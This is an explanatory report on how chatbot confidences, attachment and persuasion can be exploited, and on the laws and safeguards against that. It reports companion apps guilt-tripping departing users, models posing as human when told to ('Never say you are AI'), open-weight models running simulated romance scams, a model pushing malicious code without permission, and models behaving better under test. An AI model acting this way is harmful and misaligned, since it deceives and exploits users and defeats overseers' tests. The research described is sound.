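*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what happens when people get to know a chatbot. It reports a trial, led by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a freely available model from Meta.

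The researchers adjusted the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, which alters a model's internal activity as it writes. This gave them finer control than written instructions would, and participants couldn't talk the chatbot out of it. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, expressed feelings, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and a subject, either personal matters or British politics.

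After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people getting to like the cold versions better. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points over the month.

People grew more attached to the chatbot during the trial but liked it less. The researchers mainly measured attachment by how sad people felt when conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by almost 2 points a week across the whole trial, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the end of a daily habit more than a steadily deepening bond. Over the month, people also felt less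 and less understood by the chatbot, and its warmth made no detectable difference to their mental health or loneliness.

At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, and 44 per cent did. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high (the reported odds ratio was 2.02). That implies about 28 per cent of them said goodbye, presumably out of politeness or curiosity.

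Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the daily or the single-conversation group, so something other than the month of contact may explain part of the difference. People also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, and on average they didn't do so significantly more often with the warm versions than with the cold ones. But those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (65.6 points against 35.9), so for many of them the goodbye was more than politeness.

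The researchers also classified 23 per cent of participants as increasingly wanting the chatbot while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would fall into this group for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate was one in every 11 when they compared warm conversations about personal matters with cold ones about politics. The participants came from the general population and used a chatbot for a few minutes a day, so the estimates don't apply to someone who spends every evening on a companion app. That person could be at greater risk, or could have more to gain from the company.

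Attachment to AI companions can be strong outside experiments too. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. A company that can alter or withdraw something people would grieve for has some power over them, whether or not it knows their secrets.

### Does attachment make people easier to influence?

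Attached users may also confide more and do more of what the chatbot asks, but this is a hypothesis. Gausen suggests that an AI could use rapport, or things it has learned in a relationship, to persuade someone more effectively. The chatbot in the four-week trial was not set up to sell anything or to work against anyone.

The trial provides some hints. People who used a warm version of the chatbot were slightly more comfortable sharing personal information than those who used a cold one (by 2.5 points) and relied on the chatbot slightly more (by 2.7 points). Reliance included acting on its advice or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The subject of the conversation mattered more than warmth. People who discussed personal matters scored 6.7 points higher on comfort with sharing and 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, and both gaps widened over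 the month.

These are people's own reports, and someone who relies on a chatbot for help with a quarrel might not take a bad loan because it recommends one. Part of the difference between topics is also to be expected, because someone who has spent a month discussing railways has received less personal advice to act on.

Memory had almost no effect on attachment, in line with the five-day trial by the Google DeepMind team. People did notice the memory, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 83.6 with it and 33.0 without it on a scale of 0 to 100. But even people whose chatbot remembered nothing rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. A friendly manner can apparently make people feel known without any profile, so the attachment that worries researchers doesn't depend on stored confidences. If attached users turn out to be easier to influence, deleting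 a chatbot's memory might do little to change that.

### Replies to people who try to leave

Some companion apps already put pressure on users when they say goodbye. Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues studied these farewells. According to The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025), between 11 and 23 per cent of users announce that they are leaving, as they might to a friend, so the app has a signal before they go.

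In a study of 1,200 real farewells on six popular companion apps, more than a third of the replies discouraged the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or implying that they needed permission to go. In experiments, such replies led to up to 14 times as much further activity as an ordinary goodbye. People stayed in the conversation out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

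Fourteen times is a large ratio, but most people write very little after saying goodbye, so it could amount to a handful of extra messages. Staying to object to a rude reply is also very different from buying something, and people may quit an app that annoys them. The effect did not depend on how long someone had used the chatbot, which counts against the idea that such pressure works only on attached users. The pressure also required no personal information beyond the fact that the user was leaving.

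The farewell research grew out of earlier work in which De Freitas's team found that companion chatbots made people feel less lonely, according to the presenter of Tech Policy Press' interview *When Users Say Goodbye to AI*. Both findings can be right, because an app can comfort someone and then send messages meant to make them feel guilty for leaving.

### Who gains from using what people say

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to use these conversations. The Star points out that most companion apps make money from engagement, so they benefit from every extra minute a user spends on them. Companies that sell advertising also have a reason to care about what users say.

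Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups or ads for boots. Meta said it would not show people ads based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, a list that does not include debt or loneliness.

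A list of excluded topics can therefore miss a man who is desperate about money. OpenAI's check covers the current conversation, so it can also miss him when he asks about the car three weeks later.

Separating ads from answers probably protects people more than either kind of exclusion. Sabour and colleagues observe that shoppers know an advertiser wants to sell them something and discount what it says, but tend to take an assistant's recommendation as impartial. Their experiment suggests how much harm that trust could do if an assistant gave a sponsored answer without disclosing the sponsor. If OpenAI keeps ads and answers apart, as it says it does, the man might see an ad for an expensive loan below correct advice to compare interest rates.

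That makes the fifth premise, about motive, easy to accept in a mild form. Companies have a financial reason to use what people tell them, and some have said publicly that they do, but that doesn't mean they have a reason to manipulate. A company that sells ads to hundreds of millions of people gains little from any one bad loan and can lose a great deal if users stop trusting its answers, whereas criminals have no such reputation to protect.

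### How romance scams use confidences

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online over weeks or months and then talks them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, mostly in compounds in South-East Asia, and five scam victims. Most of the workers had been trafficked, and the researchers found many of them through charities and survivor networks.

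The interviews describe scams in which human workers collected confidences and used them to choose targets. In the first few conversations, workers had to find out a target's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. Then, one survivor explained, "the team will decide if we continue with that person." The bosses wanted to know whether the target had money and would be easy to manipulate, for instance because of loneliness. Targets who passed got weeks of friendly messages, and a senior operator took over when it was time to ask for money.

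Workers also adapted their personas and messages to the target, but the gang used the early questions to decide whom to spend time on, a step that tailoring experiments leave out. Suppose a gang has time for long conversations with 100 of the 1,000 people who answer its first message, and 20 of the 1,000 would eventually pay. If it picks 100 people at random, it will reach about two of those 20. If the early answers help it pick a group that includes ten of them, it will get five times as many victims without sending more persuasive messages.

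In the interviews, people who had seen scam organisations use language models said the practice was already widespread, including for translation. Gressel and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the staff in one operation of about 300 people worked on the first contact and the friendly conversations. They consider this work easy to automate, but the idea that software could take over most of the work is still a projection.

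*Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes an experiment in which 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners. Participants thought both were human, but one was a language model set up to text like a person. They trusted the model more, and 46 per cent installed an app when the model asked, compared with 18 per cent when the human did. Those percentages amount to about ten people and four. Installing an app for a new acquaintance during a study is also far easier than handing over one's savings, so the result shows that a model can build trust over a week, but not whether it could carry out a theft.

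In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) simulated the rest of the scam in an artificial online environment. The safeguards of the leading commercial models held up, and very small models weren't capable enough. Medium-sized models that anyone can download were capable and did not refuse, and they could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that in 21 of 190 trials across 19 models, the agent got as far as sending an email that asked for a bank transfer. All 21 trials used downloadable models. No real person received these emails, so the simulation measures what a scam would cost to attempt but doesn't show how many people would pay.

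The two teams seem to disagree about safeguards, since Gressel and colleagues found that models from all the major companies would pose as human and deny being an AI. Newer models may be stricter, but the tasks also differed. A request to befriend someone looks harmless, and the three content filters that Gressel and colleagues tried on romance-baiting conversations flagged none of them. A gang could therefore use a model with strong safeguards for the weeks of friendly conversation and have a person ask for the money, which is how the compounds already divide the work.

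There is less evidence of criminals exploiting what people have told their own chatbots. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) gives recent examples of AI used for influence, such as state-linked groups that built false identities to get hired as IT workers in Western companies. It also describes a test in which a model, without permission, tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. Neither example relied on anything people had confided. Someone who stole a companion app's chat logs would know who was lonely and have other personal details that scam workers spend days collecting. This could plausibly cause serious harm, but it is a projection.

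### How reliable does it have to be?

Research on influence techniques gives good reason to doubt that any of this gives AI much control over a particular person. Psychologists have studied these techniques for decades and mostly found small effects. In the foot-in-the-door technique, for instance, someone who has agreed to a small request is then asked for a bigger one. Meta-analyses suggest that this explains only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in whether people comply. Feeley and colleagues found in 2012 that the reverse technique, which starts with an outrageous request and retreats to a modest one, made people more likely to agree but had no significant effect on whether they followed through.

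Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that flattery and similar behaviour made people like the flatterer more but didn't necessarily bring the flatterer any reward. If chatbots work the same way, a user could be fond of one and still ignore its advice on loans. Someone trying to manipulate a particular person, such as a bank employee who can approve a payment, couldn't rely on that fondness. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that it is hard to do harm this way, and that long-term dependence on a chatbot deserves more attention than a single brilliant act of persuasion.

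The objection is strongest where success depends on a particular target, which is not the case in fraud. If a gang spends 10 cents per person sending automated messages to 100,000 people, and one in 5,000 loses $20,000, it takes $400,000 for an outlay of $10,000, despite failing with 99.98 per cent of the people it approached. Advertising also works on low success rates, though usually with far less harm to the people who respond. Small average effects can therefore coexist with serious losses for a few people. The experiments described here would have trouble detecting such losses because they mostly report averages over healthy volunteers.

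Confidences could matter most for those few, because keeping a secret makes it hard to ask for advice. Someone unsure about an offer can normally ask a friend or partner, but the man can't ask his partner about the loan without admitting to the debt, so he may consult only the chatbot. A lender or thief who learned of the secret would know that nobody else was likely to talk him out of an offer. No experiment has yet measured how much that knowledge helps a persuader.

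## Safeguards at each step, and what they cost

The man with the hidden debt types a message, a company stores part of it, and weeks later software uses it to choose an answer or an ad. A safeguard can apply at any of these steps. Stopping him from typing the secret protects him against every later use, even unforeseen ones, but he loses the help he wanted. He can speak freely if the safeguard instead limits what the company may do with the secret, but then he has to rely on the company to obey those limits.

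### Before the message is sent

Several research teams have built tools that check a message before it reaches the chatbot. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) describe three in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*. Rescriber finds personal details and helps the user remove them, CLEAR explains the relevant privacy policy and the risks, and Casper automatically replaces identifying details and warns about sensitive topics. They note that the teams behind these tools mostly studied short-term awareness and didn't systematically test whether users learned anything lasting.

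Their own tool is a panel beside a copy of ChatGPT's interface. If a message contains a name, email address, phone number, postal address, date of birth or social security number, the panel holds the message back and lists these details. The user can then delete a detail, replace it with a fake one, make some details vaguer, or send the message unchanged. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), the same team watched ten computer science students do everyday tasks, such as searching a rental contract, first without the panel and a few days later with it. The students didn't know the study was about privacy.

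Without the panel, eight of the ten participants shared most of the sensitive details and showed no sign of thinking about it. Another left out a few details at first, and the tenth hardly used the chatbot. With the panel, three of the nine who made real use of the chatbot anonymised everything it flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent everything unchanged.

Ten students are too few to show how the public would behave, and computer science students probably know more about privacy than most people. All ten used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. But several said they protected details because the panel made it easy, which suggests that effort had held them back more than indifference.

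The researchers made the panel ignore health and financial details to see whether students would look for these themselves. Only one did. Four others noticed such details, or suspected there were some, but did nothing about them. When a tool catches some secrets, people may assume it has caught them all. One student stopped anonymising anything after switching off memory and the use of chats for training.

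A panel like this would take out the man's name but leave his debt in. Removing names helps if a stranger reads the chat, but it does little to stop the company from building a profile of him, because he is logged in. A better detector could also flag the $9,000, but he would probably send it anyway. The students mostly kept whatever they thought the chatbot needed, and he can't get a realistic budget without giving that figure.

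He could leave out that his partner doesn't know. The budget doesn't depend on it, and it may be the most useful detail for anyone who wants to exploit him. A warning that flags details that aren't needed for the answer might protect him better than one that searches for names, though it would be harder to build.

Many chatbots also offer temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history and the chatbot's memory. These work well for someone who knows beforehand that a conversation will be sensitive. The man might not know, because he came for help with a budget and the debt came up along the way. He would also have to explain his situation again the next time, and the company might still keep a copy for a while for safety or legal reasons. A temporary chat also doesn't protect anyone from pressure during the conversation. In a study by Sabour and colleagues, assistants with a hidden aim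 steered people towards bad products in a single sitting.

### What the company keeps

Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT saved most of its memory entries without an explicit request, and they argue that chatbots should ask for consent before they remember something. Their figures suggest that this wouldn't be much of a nuisance. People with saved memories had about nine entries each over their whole history with ChatGPT, so a yes-or-no question before each entry would have interrupted them about nine times on average.

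OpenAI's newer memory makes it harder to ask people to approve changes to what it stores, because it works in the background and there may be no natural moment to ask. The company could show people the changes from time to time, but many would probably approve them without reading them.

People may not want less memory. Only two of the ten students who tried the privacy panel turned memory off, while seven said that memory saved them effort or improved the answers. The simulated chatbot exaggerated the inconvenience of turning memory off, because it then forgot even the previous message in the same chat. But users of real chatbots also have to repeat things when they turn memory off.

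Removing memory would probably do little to make chatbots less persuasive. Personal information added very little to persuasion in the political experiments, and memory made no significant difference to reliance in the five-day trial. The better reason to limit memory is that a thief, a court or a future owner of the company can't obtain what the company no longer has. Deleting a chat achieves this only if the company also deletes what it derived from the chat, such as a memory entry or an advertising category.

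Running the model on the user's own phone would keep the conversation from reaching the company. Ordinary encryption protects messages only in transit, and the company's servers still have to decrypt them for the model to read. But a phone can run only a fairly small model, so the advice would often be worse, and nobody could check the conversations for signs of fraud or a crisis. A private chatbot may also still be biased. If its maker instructed it to favour a particular lender, it could use the man's secret against him without the secret leaving his phone.

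Others propose a legal privilege for conversations with AI, like the one that stops a court from forcing a lawyer to reveal what a client said. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only a quarter of people knew that courts and the police can demand chats, so many users already behave as if such a privilege existed. It could help the man if he and his partner separated and the partner's lawyer asked for his chat history. But a privilege restricts only what outsiders can obtain, so the company could still use his debt to select his ads. It would also keep evidence out of court, and a badly drafted one might protect a company whose chatbot had given dangerous advice. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by giving the privilege to the user alone, so that the user could waive it and the company could not invoke it.

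### Limits on what companies may do with a confidence

Some companies already keep certain topics out of ad selection, but lists of forbidden topics have gaps, and Meta's doesn't include debt. A law could instead limit what companies use the information for, whatever the topic. A company could use what someone says to answer their question, but would need fresh permission to use it for selling. This rule would cover debt, loneliness and anything else a list might miss. It would also reduce the value of the ads that pay for free chatbots, so some people might lose a service they can't afford to replace.

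A duty of loyalty, which American legal scholars have proposed for companies that hold people's data, would go further. It is modelled on the duties of lawyers and trustees, and would require the company to put the user's interests ahead of its own when the two conflict. The man's chatbot could still recommend a loan, and use what it knows about his debt to do so, but it couldn't choose the loan on the basis of the lender's payment.

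The weakness of both rules is that nobody outside the company can see why a particular answer or ad appeared. A regulator could partly address this by creating thousands of pairs of test accounts. Both accounts in a pair would ask the same question about a car repair, but one would have mentioned a hidden debt weeks earlier. If the accounts with the debt received more offers of expensive credit, the regulator would have reason to ask the company for an explanation. The test could detect a pattern across many users, but the regulator would learn little from it about why a particular person saw a particular ad.

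### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is the most direct legal ban on AI manipulation. One part concerns manipulative techniques and another concerns vulnerable people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out the conditions for each part to apply.

For the ban on techniques, a regulator has to establish four things:

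1. Someone put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aimed to distort people's behaviour materially, or had that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decided something they otherwise would not have.
4. This caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

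There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the company meant to manipulate anyone or wait until someone is hurt, and the ban can apply even if the system learned the technique in training. One of the Commission's examples of a manipulative technique is a system that uses an individual's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages, to the point of causing significant harm.

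The rule on vulnerable people applies when a system exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, but it must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Commission gives the example of an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty. Temporary over-indebtedness may count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness doesn't count as a specific social one, because anybody can be lonely.

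If $9,000 is more than the man can repay, he might be protected as over-indebted. His dread of being found out is a personal circumstance and doesn't make him a member of a vulnerable group, so a lender who exploited only that dread would have to be caught by the ban on techniques. The message urging him to sign tonight might fall under that ban even if every sentence were true, because the Commission takes guidance from European consumer law, under which a trader can mislead people by the way it presents accurate information.

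Significant harm would be harder to establish. The Commission says that the number of people affected matters, but that the effect on each person must still be material and significant. Suppose a chatbot steers 100,000 borrowers into loans that each cost $40 more than necessary. The lender gains $4 million, but no borrower has lost much, so the Article 5 ban probably wouldn't apply, though consumer or data protection law still might.

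The standard for distorted behaviour is also hard to apply to tailored messages. Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but a message built around one man's secret may have no effect on the average person. In such cases, the Commission allows regulators to look at the specific individual. They would then need the conversation and whatever the system had stored about him, which gives companies a reason to keep records that privacy rules might otherwise require them to delete.

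A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The Commission says authorities should read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, which makes Article 5 better suited to flagrant cases than to a chatbot that leans slightly towards a sponsor.

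### American rules on companion chatbots

American states have focused on companion chatbots, and mostly on children. By June 2026, 11 states had passed laws on consumer-facing chatbots, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the total as 12 but lists the same 11.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. As Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) summarises it, companies must disclose that the companion isn't human, have a procedure for mental health crises, and give minors extra protection, including regular breaks. Individuals can sue under it, so a user doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. Similar laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

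The newer laws also regulate how companions keep people talking. Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, and IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that these include building a romantic bond, or asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them. Compared with a notice, this restriction more directly addresses the pressure that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps' replies to users who said goodbye. But it doesn't cover adults, and a general assistant that helps the man with his budget may not count as a companion.

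The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law, and it can demand documents and testimony from companies it investigates. Its power over deception could matter when people confide in a chatbot. If the chatbot promises to tell nobody while its maker stores the conversation, a regulator can check that claim.

### Telling people they are talking to a machine

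Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that people must learn this by their first interaction, unless it is obvious. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A July 2026 amendment gave older systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that it did not delay the duty to tell users. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

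Telling people that they are dealing with an AI seems to do almost nothing to protect them from persuasion, though they have a right to know regardless. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more), although nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw the label believed it.

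*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) later tested notices in live conversations. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

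Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 points with the AI label. When people could also read the instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. People in this group argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but weren't significantly angrier. They also talked slightly longer than the group without a notice, so they didn't simply give up on the conversation.

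Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the AI label failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98 per cent of people in every group, including the one that saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 31 per cent of the unlabelled readers in the American experiment thought that an AI had written the message. A good argument for a policy may be just as good whoever makes it, but knowing that someone is trying to change your mind is a reason to look for what they have left out.

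Disclosing intent reduced the shift by about 6.8 points after statistical adjustment, roughly 16 times the 0.43 points that personal information added in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The ratio is rough because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a newer model and picked issues on which people had proved easy to persuade. Still, disclosing intent looks like a far more promising way to weaken a persuasive chatbot than withholding personal information from it.

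The notice weakened the chatbot's arguments whether or not they were good, so a health service that openly tries to persuade people to get vaccinated would presumably lose some influence too. People may also stop paying attention to such notices if they see them every day. The notice also depends on the company to describe the chatbot's aims truthfully, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. For the man, the equivalent would be a line above the recommendation saying that the lender had paid for it. Nobody in this experiment was borrowing money, so we can only guess how much that line would help him.

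An AI notice may make people more candid. In the SimSensei experiment, people who believed a computer was in charge were less afraid of being judged than those who believed a person was. The AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* raises the opposite concern, that people may share sensitive information more freely when they don't know whether they are dealing with an AI. Both could happen. Someone who mistakes a scammer's software for a new friend may confide in it, while someone hiding a debt may prefer to tell a machine because it can't be shocked. The text-chat experiments found little difference on average, so regulators shouldn't count on the notice to reduce what people reveal.

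### Whether chatbots admit it when asked

A notice on the screen helps only if the company puts one there. A scammer won't, so the user has to ask. *RealityTest* (2026), the institute's paper, gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with a person. People asked directly in only 31 per cent of the replies. Others asked whether the stranger was married or could make a video call, and many didn't try to find out. People asked directly less often in dating scenarios, presumably because the question would insult a real match.

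The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six voice models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The share of answers in which a model admitted to being an AI ranged from 8 to 92 per cent among the text models and from 10 to 57 per cent among the voice models. GPT-4o scored 13 per cent and the later GPT-5.1 scored 86, so developers can evidently change this behaviour. The scores count evasive answers as failures along with outright lies, so a model that scored 8 per cent did not necessarily claim to be human in the other 92 per cent of its answers.

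How often a model identified itself as an AI depended more on the wording of the question than on the choice of model, and it also depended on the model's assigned role. Claude Opus 4.6 identified itself as an AI about 90 per cent of the time with no assigned role and 66 per cent of the time across the roles. Adding "Never say you are AI" to its instructions lowered its rate to below 5 per cent. The same sentence lowered the rate for the best models to between 3 and 27 per cent.

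Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* found that all eight flagship models it tested obeyed an instruction to hide that they were AI. Seven also claimed to be human without being told to hide it, when the task rewarded doing so. This suggests that a model's honesty about itself is easiest to switch off when the person running it wants to deceive someone, which is also when it matters most. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

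Developers could train models to admit they are AI whenever someone sincerely asks, even if the operator instructs them not to. The rule would need an exception for people who have chosen to role-play with a fictional character, and scammers would try to exploit that exception. Scammers could also switch to models that anyone can download and retrain. Even so, a dishonest business would have to do more than type a one-sentence instruction to make a model pose as human.

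### Other changes to the model

Developers can also train a model not to manipulate, but a rule against particular tactics may leave most of the influence in place. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues and by Sabour and colleagues, models with a hidden aim influenced people only slightly more when they also used manipulative tactics. Training a model not to pursue a sponsor's interests in secret would therefore protect users more than training it only to avoid appeals to guilt.

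Companies could also design their chatbots to act less as if they want a relationship with the user. Judging by the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the average user would enjoy such a chatbot almost as much and feel somewhat less sad when conversations end. But some people who are lonely or ashamed may need the warmth before they will speak at all, and we can't tell from the trial's averages how they would fare.

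Testing before release could show whether these safeguards work. European law gives companies a reason to test, because the European Commission treats incidental manipulation differently when a company has taken suitable steps to prevent likely serious harm. The results of *RealityTest* suggest that a score based on a few dozen prompts may be a poor guide to real conversations, because a slight change of wording can turn an honest answer into an evasive one. The tests would also need to include the stored memories, sponsors and operator instructions that the finished product will have, since a model that behaves well without them may behave worse with them. Some models may also recognise a test and behave better during it, which the Commission mentions as an example of deception.

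### Preventing disclosure or restricting its use

Privacy advocates can easily overlook the harm done by safeguards that make people more guarded, because it falls on people who would have been helped. In an invented example, 100 people with hidden card debts tell a chatbot everything. Good advice leads 20 of them to a cheaper loan that saves each $1,080 in a year, and five others take a bad loan that costs each $1,500 more than necessary. If a stern warning makes 40 of the 100 keep the debt to themselves, and those 40 are typical, eight people miss savings worth $8,640 in total and two avoid losses worth $3,000. If lenders were instead barred from using what people disclosed, and the rule worked only half the time, it would prevent about $3,750 of losses and everyone would still get the advice.

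On these figures, the rule beats the warning however much a bad loan costs, because it prevents an average of 2.5 bad outcomes and the warning prevents only two. But a rule does nothing against a listener who ignores it, such as a scammer. The warning is then worth giving if a bad outcome costs more than $4,320, and a romance scam that takes someone's savings easily costs more than that. So it makes sense to tell people to disclose nothing to a stranger's chatbot or an unknown app, and to rely more on limits on use when the listener is a large company that regulators can inspect and fine.

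People may not apply a warning so selectively. Someone who has learned to distrust companion apps may also play down their drinking to a hospital's screening chatbot, and clinicians can't treat symptoms they never hear about. Any estimate of how often this would happen is a guess. But the soldiers in the study by Lucas and colleagues reported very few symptoms while still on active duty, even to a friendly virtual human, and fear for their careers is a likely reason. People who expect their answers to count against them have good reason to hide them, with or without a warning.

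For a health screener, a believable limit on how answers are used may encourage more honesty than a kinder voice. The clinic could promise that answers go only to the care team, keep them out of insurance and advertising, and let an outside auditor check. Patients who believed the promise would probably tell the screener more, but their stored answers would then be more damaging if the protections failed. That is a reason to also delete early any part of the conversation the clinic doesn't need for treatment.
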